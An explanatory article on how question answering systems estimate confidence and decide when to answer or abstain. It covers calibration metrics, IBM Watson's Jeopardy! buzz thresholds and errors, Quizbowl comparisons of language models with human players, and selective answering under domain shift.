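# Calibration and error signalling in open-domain question answering systems

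## What does it mean for a question answering system to be calibrated?

An open-domain question answering system takes a question on any subject, in ordinary language, and returns an answer or declines to give one. "Open-domain" means that nobody tells the system which document holds the answer. IBM's Watson, which played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, was one such system, and today's chatbots and search assistants are others. All of them make mistakes, so a good system needs to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right, so that it can warn the user or give no answer when the chance is low.

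A system's confidence is its estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, usually given as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Error signalling is a broader term for anything that alerts the user or the system to a possible mistake, such as a low confidence figure, a hedge like "probably", or a correction from the user.

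### From question to answer

Early question answering programs covered one subject each. Baseball (1961) answered questions about American baseball games from a prepared dictionary of facts, and LUNAR (1973) let geologists query chemical data on the Apollo moon rocks. *Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) dates the open-domain task to 1999. That year the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of shared tests for search technology, asked entrants to search a collection of news articles for five snippets likely to contain the answer. From 2002 the organisers asked for the exact short answer instead.

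The classic design had three stages. Given "When was Barack Obama born?", a system first turned the question into search terms and inferred that the answer must be a date. It then fetched documents that matched the terms, and finally extracted phrases that could be the answer. There were often several of these candidate answers, and the system had to choose among them. Zhu and colleagues describe one simple method, which was to search the web for each candidate together with the words of the question and count the pages that contained both. A candidate with more pages was considered more likely to be correct, so the count served as a crude measure of confidence.

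A question answering system can give its best candidate answer or abstain, which means declining to answer. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) gives a rule for choosing between the two. The system produces a candidate answer with a confidence *c*. It gives that answer if *c* is at least a chosen threshold *γ*, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too, so where to set it depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

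Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Know Your Limits*, treat abstention as a spectrum that includes half-refusals, in which a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. They also separate the reasons for abstaining. A question may be ambiguous or have no known answer, the model may be unsure, or an answer may do harm. Refusals to avoid harm depend on policy and have little to do with confidence in the facts.

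### Language models in brief

Most current systems run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Many such models learn to predict each word from the words before it (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network processes billions or trillions of examples in pre-training, and the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

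In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples, then reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The reward can come from human ratings, or from automatic scoring where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding. Developers then add other software around the model, such as a chat window, filters and web access. Web access allows retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model to answer from.

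A language model can also answer from what it learned in training, without a source document. It assigns some probability to every possible string of words, so there is no short list of candidate answers, and it may give different answers when asked the same question several times. Developers can take a confidence figure from the model's internal probabilities, from the agreement among repeated answers, or from a number the model writes out. The same tests apply to a confidence figure from any source.

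### Measuring the match

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A system is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) credits the idea of calibration to Murphy and Epstein in 1967 and Dawid in 1982. Calibration applies to groups of answers, because a single answer given at 70% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 70% was a bad estimate.

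Suppose System A answers 100 questions. It attaches 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 48 of those are right. It attaches 50% confidence to the other 40, and 24 of those are right. The system is overconfident in its 90% answers, because only 80% of them are right, and underconfident in its 50% answers, because 60% of them are right.

A reliability diagram shows this by plotting accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated system falls on the diagonal. System A has one point below the diagonal (overconfidence) and one above it. Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two image classifiers. A small five-layer network stayed close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. So accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. They also point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

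Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number and takes those counts into account. It sorts the *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\lvert B_m \rvert}{n}\, \bigl\lvert \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr\rvert$$

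For System A this is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10. Zero would be perfect.

The number of bins can change the measured error. If all 100 answers went into a single bin, System A would have an average confidence of 74% against an accuracy of 72%, and its error would shrink to 0.02, because the overconfidence and the underconfidence would nearly cancel. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, and *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen. System A scores 0.10 with either, but the score of a system with a wide spread of confidence figures may change. As a check, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* also reports the error using bins that each hold the same number of answers.

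The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. At 50% confidence, an answer scores 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. System A's total is 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.25 = 20.2, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.202.

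A system gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability that each answer is right. If that probability is *q* and the system reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. Only the squared term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. This makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. Expected calibration error is not one, because a designer who knows that a system gets 72% of questions right can bring the error to zero by attaching 72% to every answer, however much the questions differ in difficulty.

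### A calibrated system with nothing to go on

System B answers the same 100 questions, gives every answer a confidence of 72%, and is right 72 times. Its expected calibration error is 0, and its Brier score is (72 × 0.28² + 28 × 0.72²) / 100 = 0.2016. Both are better than System A's, though the Brier score is only slightly better.

But B's confidence can't be used to decide which questions to decline, because it is 72% for every question. B answers everything with a threshold of 72% or lower, and nothing with a higher one. With a threshold of 70%, System A answers 60 questions and gets 80% of them right. It also declines 24 questions that it would have got right, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, though far from perfectly.

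System A has discrimination, which System B lacks. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes how to construct the curve by lowering a confidence threshold from top to bottom and, at each setting, plotting the share of right answers that clear it against the share of wrong answers that do. At a threshold of 70%, 48 of System A's 72 right answers clear it (67%), as do 12 of its 28 wrong ones (43%).

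The area under that curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) explains. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. System A scores about 0.62 and System B exactly 0.5.

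Why, then, does the Brier score put the two systems almost level? According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), it reflects both calibration and resolution, where resolution means how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. In this example the sum can be done by hand:

- System A: 0.0100 for miscalibration, minus 0.0096 for resolution, plus 0.2016 = 0.2020.
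- System B: 0 for miscalibration, minus 0 for resolution, plus 0.2016 = 0.2016.

The 0.2016 is 0.72 × 0.28, the part that comes from overall accuracy alone. System A does something useful and something wrong that nearly offset each other, so neither is visible in the single score.

Relabelling System A's 90% answers as 80% and its 50% answers as 60% removes its calibration error without changing the order of the answers. This kind of relabelling can't fix System B, because all of B's answers have the same confidence.

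| | System A | System A, relabelled | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 100 questions | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.2016 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy after declining the 40 least confident answers | 80% | 80% | no basis for choosing |

Calibration can also worsen without changing how well a system's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Halving all of System A's confidence figures, to 45% and 25%, raises its calibration error to 0.35 but leaves the area under its curve unchanged. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both report all three measures for this reason. *CALIBER* focuses on estimators that are well calibrated on average but cannot tell successes from failures.

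### Why abstaining well takes both

Discrimination, meaning how well confidence estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, limits how much accuracy a system can gain by abstaining. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) compares two imaginary systems that each get 40% right when they answer every question. One has perfect confidence estimates, so it gets 80% right when it answers only the half it is surest of. The other has meaningless estimates and stays at 40% however few questions it answers.

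Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of the perfect case. If a system has overall accuracy *a* and answers a share *c* of the questions, the best it could do is get every answer right when *c* is no more than *a*, and a fraction *a*/*c* of them right when *c* is larger. System A does poorly by this measure, since at 60% coverage its accuracy is 80% and the ideal is 100%. They also prove that a correction to the confidence scores cannot narrow the gap if it keeps the answers in the same order. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the answers, narrowed it most. Their main experiments did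 not involve language models, but the proof about order holds for any system that ranks its answers by confidence.

Calibration matters when the confidence number itself has to mean something, either because a user reads it or because the threshold is based on how harmful a mistake would be. An engineer with a set of questions and known answers can do without it, and find by trial the cut-off that gives the wanted accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) observes that any rescaling that strictly preserves order leaves accuracy on the selected answers unchanged. But suppose a user wants only answers with at least an 85% chance of being right. If the user takes System A's confidence at face value, it offers 60 answers, of which only 80% are right. The relabelled version offers none, which is disappointing but correct, because its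 confidence cannot pick out a group of answers that good. Offering more would take better discrimination.

Both properties also depend on which questions the system is asked. Suppose half of System B's questions are about geography, where it gets 45 of 50 right, and half are about poetry, where it gets 27 of 50. Its 72% confidence matches its overall accuracy but is off by 18 points in each subject. If users start asking only about poetry, the unchanged system becomes badly overconfident. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires confidence to match results within many subgroups as well as overall. To meet it for these two subjects, System B would have to report 90% confidence on geography and 54% on poetry, and it could then decline the poetry questions. Calibration within narrow enough subgroups therefore starts to provide discrimination as well.

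## How did Watson and other quiz-playing systems decide whether to answer?

In its first three years, 1999 to 2001, the question answering contest at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) gave systems no reason to withhold a doubtful answer. Each system could submit five ranked responses to every question. Its score for that question was 1 if the top response was right, 1/2 if the first right response came second, and so on, or 0 if all five were wrong.

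### Ranking answers by confidence at TREC

In 2002 the organisers allowed only one response to each of 500 questions, and asked each system to rank the questions from its most confident response to its least. Some questions had no answer in the collection of about a million news articles, and for those the right response was "NIL". Voorhees explains in *Evaluating the Evaluation* that the organisers made the change because in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "don't know".

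The organisers scored each list of *Q* questions with a new measure, the confidence-weighted score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{i=1}^{Q} \frac{\text{number right among the first } i \text{ responses}}{i}$$

A right answer at the top of the list counts in every term of the sum, while one at the bottom counts only in the last term. For example, a system that gets two of three questions right scores (1 + 1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.89 if it lists the wrong answer last, but (0 + 1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.39 if it lists the wrong answer first. The score depends only on which answers are right and how they are ordered, so it rewards both accuracy and discrimination but does not measure calibration.

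How well a system ranked its answers by confidence could matter more than how many it got right. One entry got 54.2% of the questions right and still beat an entry that got 19 more right, or 58.0%. Almost all the systems used question type to estimate confidence, because some types are easier than others. A few were trained on earlier years' questions to predict when their answers would be right.

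The systems did worse at recognising the 46 questions with no answer. Among the leading entries that Voorhees lists, only the overall winner did well on these. Many systems returned NIL when their search failed, whether or not the collection held an answer, and put those responses at the bottom of the list.

### How Watson found and scored its candidates

On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, three players see a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Players may stay silent on most clues. The exceptions are the Daily Double, a hidden clue that only the player who selects it can answer, and Final Jeopardy, the last clue of the game. In both cases, the player bets an amount before seeing the clue.

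IBM had a question answering system, PIQUANT, which ranked among the top five or so at TREC. Ferrucci and colleagues tried it on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues, and it got 13% right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it got only 47% right. They also tested a plain text search and a database look-up. The text search found more answers, but its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The database look-up had more reliable confidence scores but could handle few of the clues. Watson's design, called DeepQA, combined many methods of both kinds.

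Watson first looked in the clue for words that showed the type of answer required, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 such types, too many for IBM to prepare a list of answers for each. Watson then ran a range of searches over its stored encyclopedias, news articles, literary works and databases, with no access to the web, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and the later stages had little or no chance of finding it for the rest.

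Watson then cut the list to about 100 candidates in a step IBM called soft filtering, which used quick tests such as whether a candidate was likely to be the right type of thing. For each remaining candidate, it searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, to find passages that might support it.

More than 50 programs then scored the evidence using different methods. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted shared words gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score. Another compared the grammar of the clue with that of the passage, and gave Nixon a higher score because he received the pardon. For a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a program that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817,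 but not Cervantes.

Watson merged candidate answers that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores so that the evidence for one answer would not be split between two entries.

The last step turned the scores into a probability. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe the method, logistic regression. Watson multiplied each score $x_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$, added the results to a constant to get a total *E*, and converted the total to a number between 0 and 1:

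$$E = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E}}$$

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. The weights came from training on about 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. A confidence of 80% therefore meant roughly that candidates with similar evidence had been right 80% of the time. IBM also tried more elaborate methods, including neural networks, but found this simple one worked best.

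### Precision and the share of questions answered

IBM judged Watson by its precision (the share of its attempted answers that were right) at different levels of coverage (the share of questions it attempted). The developers ranked all the test questions by Watson's confidence in its answers, then plotted its precision on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

The two imaginary systems from the previous section, both with 40% accuracy, have very different curves. With perfect confidence estimates, precision stays at 100% until the system has answered 40% of the questions, and then falls steadily. With meaningless estimates, the curve is flat. A real system's curve falls between these two, and slopes more steeply if its confidence estimates are informative.

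IBM also used the curve to measure what each component contributed. Murdock and Tesauro compared Watson with and without the programs that checked whether a candidate answer was the right type. Those programs raised precision more at 70% coverage than at 100%. They therefore improved Watson's choice of which questions to answer, as well as the answers themselves.

Ferrucci and colleagues set these results beside the records of nearly 2,000 past games:

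| | Share of questions answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Winners of past games, on average | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, in his 74 straight wins | 62% | 92% |

The rows are not fully comparable. Watson's figures come from tests in which it could answer any question it chose. The human figures include only questions on which the player buzzed in first, so Jennings was probably willing to answer many more than 62%. Watson's 85% put it among typical winners, but Jennings was still clearly ahead. In practice games against former contestants, Watson was winning 64% of the time by 2010.

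### The buzz threshold

On an ordinary clue, Watson tried to buzz if its confidence in its top candidate was above a threshold. In *Knowing what it knows*, the IBM researcher Jon Lenchner says this was usually 50%. The scoring rule explains this setting, because a right answer adds the clue's value to the score and a wrong answer subtracts it. If a clue is worth *D* dollars and the chance of being right is *c*, the expected change in score is *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D*, or (2*c* − 1)*D*, which is positive whenever *c* is above 50%.

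But the aim is to win the game, so the decision to answer also depends on the opponents. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, report that many human contestants thought a 50% confidence threshold for buzzing in was too low. At 50%, a player gains nothing on average, and an opponent may gain from the player's mistake. Tesauro and colleagues replied that staying silent also gains nothing and gives opponents a better chance to score. In their simulations of average human players, staying silent on an early $1,000 clue lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.86 percentage points.

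The best confidence threshold for answering early in the game appeared to be below 50%. Tesauro and colleagues still thought 50% might have been a prudent choice, because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and its wrong answers there often helped opponents work out the right one. For example, if a clue asks for a New Jersey university and "Princeton" is wrong, the next player can be fairly sure of "Rutgers".

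The threshold could change a lot near the end of a game. With five or fewer clues left, Watson could calculate a new one in a second or two by simulating the rest of the game. In one practice game, it had $28,000 and its nearest opponent had $13,500 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800. A player who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice any opponent's score can guarantee a win by betting nothing. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $27,200, still more than twice $13,500. Watson would lose its guaranteed win only if the opponent got the clue right, which Watson could prevent by answering correctly first. Trying to answer therefore added no risk, so the best threshold was zero.

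Tesauro and colleagues also calculated Watson's confidence thresholds for a final $2,000 clue against opponents with $13,000 and $6,600. With just under $13,000, Watson should buzz if it is at least 12% confident, because a right answer would put it in the lead. With just over $13,000, it already leads and should buzz only if it is at least 65% confident. With $23,000, it should not buzz at all, because even a right answer would leave it short of the $26,000 it needs to double the nearest opponent's score.

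In this design, the confidence score estimated only the chance that an answer was right, and the threshold accounted for the stakes. Such thresholds are useful only if the confidence scores are well calibrated.

### What the televised errors show

Watson played two games against Jennings and Brad Rutter, another champion, over three broadcasts in February 2011. It won with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. A panel on the screen showed Watson's top three candidates, its confidence in each, and the current threshold, so viewers could see how close it had come to giving another answer or not answering.

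Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and its second largest after a Second World War battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" The correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

Accounts differ on how confident Watson was in its answer of Toronto. The trade magazine eWeek and Good Morning America both give about 30%, drawing on an analysis that David Ferrucci, the project's leader, wrote for IBM's blog. Mind Matters, in *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019), quotes Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project and put Watson's confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, its second candidate. Baker's account is more detailed, but neither account explains the difference.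 Both figures for Toronto are well below 50%, and Baker notes that Watson would not have buzzed on a normal clue.

Ferrucci explained that Watson had learned to give category names little weight because they often don't describe the answer. In *The best books on Watson*, Baker gave Roell the example of a clue about a masterpiece featuring Holden Caulfield in a category on American novelists, where the answer is the book, not its author. Watson also had evidence linking Toronto to the United States, including several American towns with that name and a Toronto baseball team in the American League. Northwestern University reported that Ferrucci later said Watson would have got the clue right if it had begun "What U.S. city's".

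Watson chose the wrong candidate but correctly gave it a low confidence. The rules forced it to answer, and the five question marks showed the audience that it was guessing. IBM had considered letting Watson say "I don't know" in such cases, but decided to let it guess. Watson bet only $947 on the clue, which limited its loss, but the small bet does not reflect its low confidence in Toronto because players bet before they see the clue.

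Watson also had to answer Daily Doubles, even when its confidence was low. On one, it correctly answered "Baghdad" with 32% confidence, the Associated Press (2011) reported. On another, about a 1959 book, it wrongly answered "Dorothy Parker" with 14% confidence and assigned 10% to the right answer, *The Elements of Style*, according to eWeek. Even a perfectly calibrated system would be wrong about six times in seven when it answered with 14% confidence.

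Two mistakes on the first night are more serious as failures of confidence estimation because they came on ordinary clues, where Watson could have stayed silent. It buzzed only when its confidence was above the threshold.

One clue asked for the decade in which Oreo cookies first appeared. Jennings answered "20s", which was wrong, and Watson then answered "1920s" (eWeek, *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies*). The host, Alex Trebek, replied, "No, Ken already said that" (Los Angeles Times, *IBM’s Watson on Jeopardy*, 2011). Watson received its clues as text and could not hear the other players. A human player would have ruled out the 1920s and turned to the next most likely decade. Watson's confidence in its answer may have been reasonable when calculated, but Jennings's mistake had made it out of date. This limitation put Watson at a disadvantage throughout the match,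 because its opponents could learn from its wrong answers.

The other clue asked for the "anatomical oddity" of the American gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg. Jennings answered that he was missing a hand, and Watson answered "leg". Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, points out that a leg is a body part, not an oddity. Ferrucci blamed the word "oddity", because recognising something as odd depends on knowing what is normal. Watson had found the right subject but returned only part of the answer. Strong evidence connecting Eyser with a leg could raise its confidence without showing that "leg" answered the question. In 2002, the TREC judges had marked similar responses "not exact", which counted as wrong.

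Watson also misread the type of answer on a clue about stolen art, naming an artist instead of a period of art. IEEE Spectrum noted that the right answer was among Watson's candidates but had a low probability. Ferrucci and colleagues had already identified the type check as a common source of critical errors.

### Learning within a category

Watson did receive one kind of feedback during the game. Once a player got a clue right or Trebek gave the answer, the show sent Watson the correct answer as a text message. IBM's blog post on the first broadcast described the effect in a category where each clue mentioned events and the answer was the decade they had in common. Watson struggled at first, but by the fourth and fifth clues the candidate answers on the screen showed that it had adjusted.

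According to Lenchner, the correct answers helped Watson in two ways. They let it check whether it had interpreted the category correctly, so that it could find better answers to the remaining clues. They also improved its estimate of how well it was doing in that category, which made its confidence more accurate. This feedback was reliable, but the corrections that users give to later systems may not be.

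Watson chose its clues partly to gain this information. Once the Daily Doubles were gone, it picked the lowest-value clue in a category that still had several valuable ones left, to learn what the category was about at low risk. Tesauro and colleagues found that choosing clues this way added only 0.3 percentage points to Watson's chance of winning simulated matches. Strong human players noticed the habit and sometimes started with the highest-value clues to deny Watson the practice. There was some evidence that Jennings and Rutter did this in the televised match.

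### Quizbowl and the choice of when to answer

In *Jeopardy!*, players see the whole clue before anyone can buzz. Quizbowl, a trivia contest for teams, uses questions several sentences long that start with obscure facts and end with easy ones. A player can interrupt at any point, so a system has to keep deciding whether to answer now or wait for more information.

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5. A system with 50% confidence gains an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points by buzzing now. If the next sentence would raise its confidence to 90%, waiting gains an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points, provided nobody else answers first. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the question to an opponent is above about 70%. This calculation leaves out the points the opponent would gain, which are a reason to buzz somewhat sooner.

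*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used this format to compare the calibration of language models with that of people. Expert writers produced 243 questions using a program that showed them how GPT-3.5 responded to each sentence. They tried to keep the model's guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, while making sure that most people could answer by the end. In three live competitions, 17 experienced human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct) then played 93 matches.

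The researchers calculated in advance when each model would buzz. They computed its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and set a threshold using records of human play on older, ordinary questions. When the confidence passed the threshold, the moderator stopped reading and announced the model's answer.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams, especially early in the question. At its peak, the best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly more than twice as often as the best model. Differences in knowledge do not fully explain these results, because the top models' guesses were more accurate than those of the bottom three-quarters of the human players for most of each question, yet those players usually had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes.

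Sung and colleagues asked 15 players to write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz, in order to separate knowledge from confidence. On most questions, players with a right guess were more than 50% likely to buzz, while models with a right guess were less than 45% likely. When the guess was wrong, the models were usually more likely to buzz than the players. Changing the models' confidence threshold for buzzing could not fix both problems, because their confidence was worse than the players' at distinguishing right guesses from wrong ones.

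The set-up may exaggerate the gap. The writers designed the questions to mislead a language model but not people, while the thresholds came from easier questions that weren't designed this way. The human players were also experienced at deciding whether to buzz. Sung and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a slightly higher ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players in every subject. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

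Sung and colleagues also propose a score, CALSCORE, that takes human performance into account. For each clue *t*, let $c_t$ be the model's confidence, let $g_t$ be 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let $h_t$ be an estimate, from the human buzzes, of the share of people who have already answered correctly. The score for a question is

$$\text{CALSCORE} = 1 - r\bigl(\text{average over } t \text{ of } (1 - h_t)\, g_t\, c_t\bigr)$$

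where *r* rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. The factor $1 - h_t$ gives more weight to clues that still puzzle people, because users are least able to spot a model's mistake when they don't know the answer themselves. With confidence figures that the models wrote out, GPT-4 did best at 0.588 and Mistral-7b-Instruct did worst at 0.881.

CALSCORE reflects how well a model answers questions as well as how well its confidence matches its accuracy, so it differs from calibration as the previous section defined it. A model that gives every guess 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it gets a mediocre score because its right and wrong guesses cancel out. To score perfectly, a model must be fully confident, always right, and ahead of every human.

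The models did best when a question contained names closely tied to the answer, even on obscure subjects, and worst when it described something without naming it or when several answers seemed plausible. One question about the writer Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly answered "Alice Walker". For a question about Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, the models' answers included "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, and no human player gave an answer that far off.

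## When should a system answer, and when should it decline?

Watson's usual threshold of 50% came from the scoring rule of *Jeopardy!*, in which a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one wins. Different penalties and rewards require different thresholds. The general rule for setting the threshold goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 how a pattern classifier should balance mistakes against refusals.

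### The break-even chance

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1 - p)L = p(1 + L) - L, \qquad \text{which is above 0 when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

A system should therefore give its most likely answer only if that answer's chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the system should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives Watson's 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The right penalty depends on the use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator.

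In this example, *L* = 3 and the system's chances of answering four questions correctly are 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The table adds the questions one at a time, starting with the one the system is most likely to get right.

| Questions answered | Chance on the last one added | Its expected score | Total expected score | Coverage | Expected share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
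| 1 | 0.95 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 75% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 | 100% | 34% |

The best policy is to answer only the first two questions, for an expected score of 1.0. Answering all four gives −1.4, which is worse than answering none. Average accuracy can be above the threshold even when one of the answers lowers the expected score. In the third row, the system answers three questions with an expected accuracy of 78%, above the threshold of 75%, but it would do better to decline the third.

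The rule depends on the true chance that each answer is correct, but a system has only estimates. Suppose it estimates 0.85 for the third question when the true chance is 0.6. It answers for an estimated gain of 0.4 points but loses 0.6 on average, so its expected total falls from 1.0 to 0.4. An equally large error is harmless if the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold. If the system estimated 0.55 instead of 0.3 for the fourth question, it would still decline.

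A stricter threshold would not fix this. The third question now ranks above the second, so any threshold high enough to exclude the third also excludes the second, leaving a total of 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. A question answering system could likewise use a higher threshold for subjects on which it is overconfident.

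### Risk-coverage curves

The last two columns of the table trace a risk-coverage curve, which plots the share of answers that are wrong against the share of questions answered as the threshold falls. IBM drew the same curve for Watson, but plotted the share of answers that were right. Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to one number, either the area under it, where smaller is better, or the largest coverage that keeps accuracy at some target, such as 80%.

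The curve shows which combinations of risk and coverage a system can reach, and the cost of a mistake determines which of them is best. A formula in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rescaled to the scoring used here, connects the two:

$$\text{average score per question} = (1 + L) \times \text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - \text{threshold})$$

With two of the four questions answered, the formula gives 4 × 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.75) = 0.25 per question, or 1.0 in total. It also shows that if a system's accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold, as it is for many systems, the system would have scored more by declining every question.

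### Unfamiliar questions

A confidence threshold that works for one kind of question can fail for another, because answers given with the same confidence can differ in accuracy, as they did for System B's geography and poetry questions.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang ran an early experiment on this problem. They trained a language model called BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answered each question by picking out a phrase from a passage it was given, which is easier than open-domain question answering. They then tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from a set it had not seen in training, such as news or trivia questions.

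"Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift" first measured confidence by the probability that the model gave to its chosen phrase. These probabilities worked well on SQuAD but were too high on unfamiliar questions, so the model did not decline enough of them. On a mix of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, the model could answer 48% while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered.

They next trained a calibrator, a small separate program, to predict whether the model's answer was right. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. Trained only on SQuAD questions, the calibrator raised coverage to 54%. Adding questions from a second dataset, different from the one in the test, raised it to 56%. Training on one kind of unfamiliar question therefore helped slightly with another kind. Perfect confidence estimates would have let the same model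 answer 75% of the questions.

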